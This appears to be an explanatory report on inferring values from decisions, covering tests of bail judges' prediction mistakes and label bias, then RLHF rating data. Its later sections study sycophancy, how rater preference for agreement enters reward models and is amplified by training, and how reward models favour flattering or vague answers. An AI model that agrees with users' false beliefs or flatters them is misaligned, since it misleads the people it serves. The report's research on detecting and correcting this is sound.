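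Rambachan suggests that analysts justify an exclusion restriction by adopting other researchers' assumptions, appealing to legal or social rules about what judges should ignore, or repeating the analysis under different restrictions. Repeating the analysis shows how complicated a judge's values would have to be to explain her decisions, but not whether they are that complicated.

Facts outside the file can also violate the restriction. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* notes that someone in jail may lose a job or a home, or have to stop taking medication. These harms can differ between two defendants whom the test treats as alike. Rambachan and Ludwig explain that such a difference threatens the conclusion only if it affects risk and values in opposite ways. A father with sole care of small children may be more likely to miss a hearing, and the judge may also be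 more reluctant to jail him. She would then knowingly release a riskier person, and the test could wrongly count this as a prediction mistake. If his children instead made him more likely to attend, his lower risk and the judge's reluctance would both favour release, and the test would not make this error.

### What the test found in New York

Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases in the New York City data, a total of 243,118 cases. The files contained so many combinations of facts that the full sample had only about four cases per combination, too few to compare directly. So he trained a model on the outcomes of defendants whom other judges had released, and used it to sort each judge's defendants into ten groups by predicted risk. He ran the test under four assumptions about what may affect a judge's values.

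| What may affect the judge's values | Judges who fail the test | After correcting for testing many judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the defendant | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The correction allows for the possibility that a few of the 25 judges fail by chance. The usual summary, that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic prediction mistakes, means at least 5 of these 25. Rambachan (2024), the version published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics, keeps the 20 per cent figure, but its abstract refers to "misconduct risk" where the earlier text refers to failure to appear. Courthouse News reported that replacing judges with algorithms would be 20 per cent more accurate, which confuses the share of judges who make mistakes with the size of the improvement.

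More judges fail in the last row than in the second, which is odd because letting the charge affect their values should make their decisions easier to defend. This is probably because Rambachan rebuilt the risk groups for each assumption, which changed which misrankings the test could detect.

The bounds depend on random assignment of cases to judges. A statistical check of this assignment found no problem overall but found one among young black defendants. This matters because, when the analysis allowed race and age to affect judges' values, the largest misranking involved black defendants for three quarters of the judges who failed before the correction.

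The results also depend on which outcomes the test counts. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted any new arrest as well as any failure to appear, at least 64 per cent of judges failed. But a judge who followed New York law, and so ignored the risk of a new arrest, could fail this version without misjudging the risk that a defendant would fail to appear. In another version, which allowed judges to give different weights to missed hearings, non-violent crime and violent crime, at least 20 per cent still failed.

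The largest misrankings all involved defendants in the two safest or the two riskiest of the ten groups. When Rambachan and Ludwig tested only the groups in the middle, every judge passed. This doesn't show that judges predict well for those groups, because even a judge who was guessing would probably pass. The middle groups have similar risks, so a released group's failure rate is unlikely to exceed the highest possible rate for a jailed group.

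Rambachan also estimated how the judges' predictions go wrong. Suppose one group of defendants fails to appear 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent. The odds of failure are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, so they differ by a factor of 16. If a judge believes the figures are 67 and 33 per cent, her odds are 2 to 1 and 1 to 2, which differ by a factor of only 4, so she underreacts to the difference in risk. A judge who believes the figures are 75 and 43 per cent also underreacts, because those odds differ by a factor of 4 too.

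The method can't tell these two judges apart, because one judge's greater pessimism about defendants in general has the same effect on decisions as a stronger dislike of missed hearings. It can only show that both judges see too small a difference between the groups. For the New York judges who failed the test, every estimate precise enough to be informative showed that they underreacted to the difference between the safest and riskiest groups. Rambachan thinks the judges may not pay enough attention to facts in the file, but he didn't test that explanation.

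For a system that learns values, the share of decisions affected may matter more than the share of judges. Rambachan and Ludwig calculated the smallest share of a judge's decisions that an analyst would have to set aside so that consistent values could explain the rest. Among the judges who failed before the correction, the median share was 31 per cent when race and age could affect values, and the range was 6 to 42 per cent.

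### Replacing some decisions or all of them

If judges misjudge risk mainly at the extremes, an algorithm could decide those cases and leave the others to the judge. Rambachan compared this with replacing the judge entirely. He scored each arrangement by the harm from missed hearings and needless detentions, and varied how much a needless detention counted relative to a missed hearing. Because of the missing outcomes, he compared the lowest score for each arrangement that was consistent with the data.

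For judges who had failed the test, letting the algorithm decide only the cases in the two safest and two riskiest groups was at least as good as the judges' own decisions at every weight, and up to 20 per cent better at some. Economists would say that this rule "weakly dominates" the judges' decisions, though the abstract of the 2024 version omits "weakly". Rambachan picked these groups after finding the mistakes there, and he evaluated the rule on the same judges, so it might do less well with new ones.

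Replacing judges entirely with the algorithm gave better results at most weights, but equal or worse results when a needless detention was counted as 0.3 to 0.8 times as bad as a missed hearing. At some weights, the worst-case score fell by up to 25 per cent. The losses came where the algorithm released about as many people as the judges did. Rambachan's explanation is that these judges' values were then close to the ones used for scoring, and that they had useful private information about the defendants in the middle groups. The algorithm could also do worse than judges who had passed the test.

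These findings are less favourable to algorithms than those of the 2018 bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, partly because comparing worst cases penalises a rule that releases people whom judges jailed. A lower worst-case score means that the data don't guarantee as good a result from the algorithm, but its actual result might still be better.

### Judges who override an algorithm's advice

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see an algorithm's risk score and recommendation but often override the recommendation. They calculated each judge's misconduct rate, the share of defendants she released who failed to appear or were arrested again, and compared it with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants.

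Comparing a judge with an algorithm at the same release rate separates leniency, which is one kind of value, from skill at judging risk. Suppose a judge ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does but wants to release 80 per cent of them, while the algorithm recommends releasing 70 per cent. She will override many recommendations to jail, but her misconduct rate will match the algorithm's when it also releases 80 per cent. If a judge's misconduct rate is higher than the algorithm's at the same release rate, she has released riskier people than she needed to.

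By this measure, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, and nearly 70 per cent of judges would have done at least as well by overriding at random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. The two groups used the recorded facts in very similar ways, so the difference seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

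Angelova and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions from the recorded facts. The less accurate judges did worse than the model, as judges in New York had, but the more accurate ones did better.

Both results depend on what the judges were trying to do. By law, they could consider a fact only if it was relevant to the risk of misconduct, and the researchers treated limiting that risk as the judges' goal. The results were similar for different definitions of misconduct and within groups of defendants with the same race, age, education or severity of charge, so an aim tied to one of those facts is less likely to explain the poor performance. But these checks don't cover a judge who releases a riskier defendant for the sake of his children, and the judge's release rate alone wouldn't reveal that aim.

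After hearing a case in which someone had committed a serious violent offence while on release, the less accurate judges jailed more unrelated, low-risk defendants, but misconduct rates didn't detectably change. This pattern is hard to justify by any aim the law allows. The judges may have temporarily overestimated the risk, or they may have feared being blamed for the next such crime.

The personal consequences of a decision may also affect judges. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations made lenient bail decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in borderline cases. Albright finds this consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for certain decisions. For instance, a judge who follows a lenient recommendation may expect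 less criticism if the defendant reoffends. If so, a system that inferred values from her decisions would mistake her fear of criticism for a view about how much risk justifies jail.

### When the recorded outcome is misleading

All these comparisons use a recorded outcome as a proxy for what matters. A missed hearing counts the same whether the defendant fled or couldn't leave work. New arrests are a more troublesome measure because they depend on the police as well as the defendant.

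Suppose two men each have four past arrests. One lives where police make an arrest for half of all offences, so he has probably committed about 8. The other lives where they make an arrest for a quarter, so he has probably committed about 16. Suppose men like them commit 12 offences on average, and each man's future offending falls halfway between his past level and that average. The first man will then commit 10 offences and the second 14, but police will arrest the first man 5 times and the second 3.5 times on average. A model that knows where they live will correctly predict more arrests for the first man, and a court that treats arrests as crimes will wrongly conclude that he is more dangerous.

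Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove a general version of this for models that are linear in the added fact. If, given the model's other facts, the added fact makes the recorded outcome more likely but the true outcome less likely, leaving it out improves predictions of the true outcome. They also tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests. They had to simulate how many crimes people commit, because nobody observes the true number. Whether leaving out the neighbourhood improved these predictions depended on the relation they assumed between neighbourhood and crime.

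This also affects the misranking test. A judge who knows about the heavy policing may make allowances for it and release the first man. If the recorded outcome is a new arrest, she may appear to have underestimated his risk even though her estimate was more accurate than the model's.

The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, explain that it predicted costs well for both black and white patients, so checking it against costs revealed no problem. Yet black patients had more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same score, because unequal access to care meant that less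 money was spent on black patients than on equally ill white patients. Mhasawade and colleagues point out that making such a model predict the biased measure more accurately for each group can itself make the model unfair by the true measure.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues returned to this case using synthetic data that Obermeyer's team had released. They trained two models to predict costs, one on patients' current health alone and the other on their demographics and past costs as well. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The simpler model found more of these patients, and selected more black patients, however many places the programme had. The researchers could make this comparison because the data contained a more direct measure of need than costs. Bail files have no such measure of how much crime a released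 defendant commits.

Even the better measure involves a choice. Counting chronic diseases ranks someone with three mild conditions as needier than someone with one severe condition, and a programme might reasonably prefer to help whoever would benefit most. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that making decisions about individuals by predicting their future raises serious moral concerns of its own, and they include pretrial risk scores among their examples.

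### Which parts are empirical and which are normative

In the example of the 200 defendants, the failure rates among those released are facts. The limits on the failure rates among those jailed are also empirical, given random assignment, which researchers can partly check. By arithmetic, then, no single threshold fits the judge's decisions. But the data can't show that she should have had a single threshold. That requirement comes from the exclusion restriction, which can mean two things.

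The assumption that missed hearings matter only as a sign of risk may be an empirical claim about what the judge cares about. The record can't confirm that claim, because a judge with separate thresholds could have made the same decisions. A researcher could ask her, but would then have to trust her account of her own motives. Correcting her decisions serves her values if the claim is true and overrides them if it is false.

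Alternatively, the restriction may be a rule about what judges are allowed to value, as when New York law let them consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear. This normative assumption makes the correction easier to justify. A judge who fails the test has then either predicted badly or acted on a value the law excludes, and a court may want to correct her in either case, even without knowing which it was. But the corrected system would follow the law's values and might have learned nothing about the judge's.

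Replacing every decision requires a further normative choice about how to weigh a needless detention against a missed hearing. The swap of 20 defendants didn't require this choice, because it reduced the number of missed hearings without changing the number of people in jail. An algorithm should release a defendant with a 30 per cent chance of failing to appear if a needless detention is half as bad as a missed hearing, but jail him if it is a quarter as bad. The choice of weights matters most where Rambachan found that algorithms could do worse than judges.

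## Ratings used to train language models

Companies that build chatbots record comparisons in which a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the one she prefers. Developers fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, to many of these choices, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nobody supplies the true quality of an answer at any stage, so the chatbot is trained to produce whatever raters tend to prefer.

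### From comparisons to a reward

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which is the Boltzmann rule applied to two options. If r(y) is the score of answer y, the probability that a rater prefers y to another answer y′ is

P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

If raters chose y in a share p of comparisons, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(p / (1 − p)), as in the crisps and salad example.

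Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. One answer goes along with the mistake and the other corrects it. If raters split evenly, the two answers get the same score. If 53 per cent prefer the agreeable answer, its score is higher by ln(0.53 / 0.47), or about 0.12. The formula has no separate term for a pull that raters wouldn't endorse on reflection, like the temptation in the crisps example, so the pull becomes part of the score. Collecting more ratings would give a more exact estimate of the 53 per cent, but wouldn't remove the pull.

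The next stage of training can turn this small lead into a large one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(k r) and rescales, where k reflects how strongly training favours answers with higher r. With k = 10, a chatbot that gave the two answers equally often before this stage would agree with the user 77 per cent of the time after it.

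Shapira and colleagues also prove when raters' bias towards agreement carries over into the reward. If the formula fits the raters' choices exactly, agreeing answers get a higher average score than correcting ones whenever the log-odds of raters preferring the agreeing answer, averaged over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer, are positive. Counting votes can give a different result. For example, an agreeing answer might beat each of nine correcting answers 60 per cent of the time but lose to an excellent tenth 99 per cent of the time. It would win 54 per cent of all comparisons, but the log-odds of the one heavy loss would outweigh those of the nine narrow wins, so its score would be about 0.09 below the average for the correcting answers.

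### Do raters prefer flattery?

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how people respond to it in two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people read about a quarrel and an AI system's advice on it. In the other, people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. In both, the advice either affirmed what the person had done or didn't.

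In both experiments, participants rated the affirming advice about 9 per cent higher in quality. The advice also made them more certain they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends (by 28 per cent in the first experiment and 10 per cent in the second). A reward model trained on those ratings would score affirming advice higher. Whether the ratings were mistakes depends on what the participants wanted, since the advice did give comfort to anyone who mainly wanted that.

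Existing rating data show a weaker and less uniform preference for agreeable answers. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable each answer was in three datasets of human comparisons, and to judge whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

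| Dataset and raters | All claims | User is right about a fact | User is wrong about a moral or personal matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, people in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore harmless, because the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that it may still teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general, much as the driving system learned to rely on the brake indicator. The Chatbot Arena figure in the last column is the worrying one. It fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts, because they share the misconception in the prompt. But the three datasets differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested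 the conjecture directly.

Reward models also show this tilt toward agreement. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models preferred agreeable answers about as often as people did, but favoured jargon and vagueness much more than people did. So the models' preference for agreement seems to come from the raters, while at least some of the preference for jargon arises in training.

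Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops training from making the chatbot more sycophantic while changing the result of training as little as possible, though they haven't trained a chatbot this way. To apply the penalty, someone has to decide which beliefs are false. That is feasible for a belief about the capital of Australia, but not for a user's belief that she was right to stop speaking to her sister.

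Correcting for a bias in ratings can also remove something people want. Raters tend to prefer longer answers, and developers often treat this as a bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which two ways of correcting for length made reward models worse at predicting people's preferences overall. On prompts where people wanted the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

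### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings don't express a preference, even a biased one. This report has so far assumed that they do. The paper draws on survey research from the 1960s by Philip Converse, who found that people asked the same political question twice, months apart, often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

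The researchers suggest four checks on whether a rater has a stable preference. She should give similar scores to the same item on different days, to the same request in different words, and to the same pair of answers in either order. Her scores should also be consistent across items that involve the same value. Most rating datasets contain no repeated items, so the researchers chose two, PRISM and PluriHarms, that allowed some of these checks. In PRISM, people score chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100.

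Two scores from the same rater counted as inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more on very similar items. The typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56 per cent of the similar pairs she scored, and the typical PluriHarms rater on 37 per cent. The overall rate for PRISM is less certain. It is 20 per cent in the main analysis but 55 per cent in an appendix that uses far more pairs.

For a stricter test, the researchers took 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had given different scores to identical answers from the same chatbot. They sorted these cases into four types.

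| Type | Cases | Example and scores | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference to report | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: she forms one on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact: the task or her attention failed | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
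| Genuine preference, not yet settled | 1 | A reply agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

The content being rated distinguishes a non-attitude from a constructed preference. People are unlikely to have views about a greeting that would explain scores of both 10 and 100, but the same person could find the reply about Kanye West balanced one day and evasive the next. The researchers made these judgements themselves and acknowledge that others might sort borderline cases differently. They looked only at contradictory scores, so the table doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

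PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so the researchers compared differently worded ones. For three pairs that they considered equivalent, the same rater's scores for the two prompts differed by more than 30 points 16.7 per cent of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for ways to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. In another four pairs, the researchers considered one prompt worse than the other, but raters scored it as clearly less harmful 7.9 per cent of the time.

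### What happens when the inconsistent raters go

In the paper's best-known result, removing highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts and changes mean ratings by about 13 points out of 100. Both figures come from PluriHarms and need some explanation.

They rest on a different measure of inconsistency, which doesn't need repeated items. The researchers grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater, they divided the variance of her scores within a theme by the variance expected for a random selection of prompts she had scored. A ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme doesn't help predict her scores.

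The more consistent half of raters scored prompts 13.19 points higher for harm, on average, than the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points, half that difference.

To reach a verdict on each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the consistent half of raters, instead of from everyone, reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half reversed it on 11. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6 per cent. If there were about 150 prompts, the two counts added together would fit that percentage, and removing the inconsistent raters would have reversed about 11 per cent of verdicts.

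The direction of the change is more interesting than its exact size. If inconsistency were only noise, the two halves should give about the same average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements make the combined ratings too permissive. But their measure also counts careful raters as inconsistent. One PluriHarms prompt asks which household items people misuse for self-injury, in order to avoid the risks, and another asks much the same without giving that reason. A rater who scores them 20 and 80 has high variance within the theme, while one who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-injury has low variance. If many of the "inconsistent" raters were judging case by case, removing them would remove a tolerant view from the ratings and make the chatbot refuse more requests. The researchers leave open whether filtering raters produces better reward models.

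### Consistent answers to a different question

Consistency checks can't detect a rater who steadily applies a different standard. When asked which answer is more helpful, one rater may pick the more informative answer, another the more comforting one, and a third the one she can act on. Each would pass a repeat test, and each has a real preference, but training a reward model on their pooled choices treats them as answers to the same question. Researchers can find such differences through interviews or by testing statistically whether groups respond differently to the same item, but somebody still has to decide which meaning of "helpful" the chatbot should learn.

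Filtering raters by consistency would remove those who click at random but keep those who always reward flattery, who may do more harm. If three-quarters of raters split evenly between two answers and the rest click at random, the overall split stays even and the reward gap stays at zero. If the rest always pick the more flattering answer instead, that answer wins 62.5 per cent of the time and its reward is 0.51 higher.

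A good objection to the whole project is that variable answers may express weak but real preferences. Someone who picks answer A over answer B in 75 per cent of contexts seems to prefer A somewhat, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts this rate to a modest gap of about 1.1. On this view, the rater who gave the Kanye West reply scores of 87 and 54 values balance and dislikes evasion, and dropping her scores would discard evidence of her ambivalence.

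Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences and say that training on them can be defensible. They object that the formula treats two other cases the same way. A rater may have no preference, or her choices may follow something irrelevant, such as which answer came first. If A came first three times out of four, a rater who always picks the first answer would also choose A 75 per cent of the time. Developers can deal with order by shuffling the answers, on the same mild assumption about position that search engines make. Wording is harder to deal with, because changing it sometimes changes what a person is asking for.

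### Letting a model decide which ratings are biased

Another approach keeps every rating but gives some less weight than others. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, put β back into the Bradley-Terry formula and give each rating its own value of β. One of their examples is the Linda problem. After reading that Linda is outspoken and worries about discrimination, most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

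A language model reads the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The rating then gets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−c (θ − D)))

where θ is a threshold and c sets how sharply trust falls around it. In the larger of two tests, c was 30 and θ was 0.4, so a rating with D = 0.3 got a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 got 0.05. A rating with a β near zero has almost no effect on the reward model. The method therefore ignores suspect ratings and doesn't try to work out what the rater should have said.

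The researchers took questions with known right answers and paired each right answer with one that a particular bias would produce. Instead of using human raters, they simulated raters who often preferred the biased answer. They trained a reward model on these simulated preferences, used it to train a chatbot, and measured how often the chatbot gave the right answer to 2,900 new questions. Before this training, it was right 42.4 per cent of the time.

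| Share of ratings that favour the biased answer | Right answers with β fixed at 1 | Right answers with varying β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

These large improvements seem to come from the judge, a small model called Mistral-7B-Instruct. The chatbot reached 82.7 per cent even when the ratings were split evenly between the two answers and so gave no information about which was right. The judge could pick out the biased answer in 82.2 per cent of validation pairs. For individual biases that the judge identified correctly more than 85 per cent of the time, the method added over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β, but it added at most one point where the judge was close to guessing. In a smaller test with a stronger judge, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, the varying β again far outperformed a fixed one, but with only 21 test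 questions the gain over the untrained chatbot could be chance.

The judge also had help from known answers. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each type of bias to find the types on which the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its verdicts on those. They also chose c and θ by testing performance on questions with known answers. This is a small amount of information for logic puzzles, but questions about values have no answer key. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule what people say. They reply that they do so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. That defence applies to the Linda problem but not to a lonely user's preference for the warmer of two answers.

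Language models that rate answers can have biases of their own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that language model judges favoured sycophantic and vague answers more than people did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose instructions emphasised values like empathy and social harmony. The model wrongly agreed with users about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. They deliberately chose values likely to have this effect, so the result shows that it can happen but not that it is typical.

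### Checking raters' working conditions

Raters' working conditions may also cause errors in their ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under prolonged strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. Reporters and researchers have documented low pay, high workloads and repeated exposure to violent material among content moderators and safety labellers, who sometimes work for the same contractors. There is much less evidence about the people who compare chatbots' answers.

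The Sydney calculation shows how such an effect could enter the reward. If raters make a fifth of their judgements under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall preference for that answer rises from 50 to the same 53 per cent. The shift is also harder to measure when raters share conditions, because their judgements are correlated. In the researchers' illustrative figures, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

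All these inputs are hypothetical. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk state five predictions. One is that raters' preference for comforting answers grows with their exposure to distressing content, which only companies' private data could test. They also plan a pilot study that would give 200 prompts to three versions of an open model and measure features of the replies, such as how soon they offer validation. They report no results. The pilot would test whether their measures work, not whether tired or distressed raters caused the features being measured. GPT-4o, not people, supplied preference ratings used to train the pilot's models.

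The audit would use the judgement of a rested, well-supported rater as a proxy for true values, as the radiology example used diagnoses made early in a shift. This is easy to accept when strain makes raters skim, but less obvious when the prompt comes from someone who is grieving, because a rater who is struggling herself may know better what helps. Companies have good reasons to improve raters' working conditions whatever an audit finds. If raters' preferences changed afterwards, that would show that conditions affect ratings, but not which ratings were closer to what users value.
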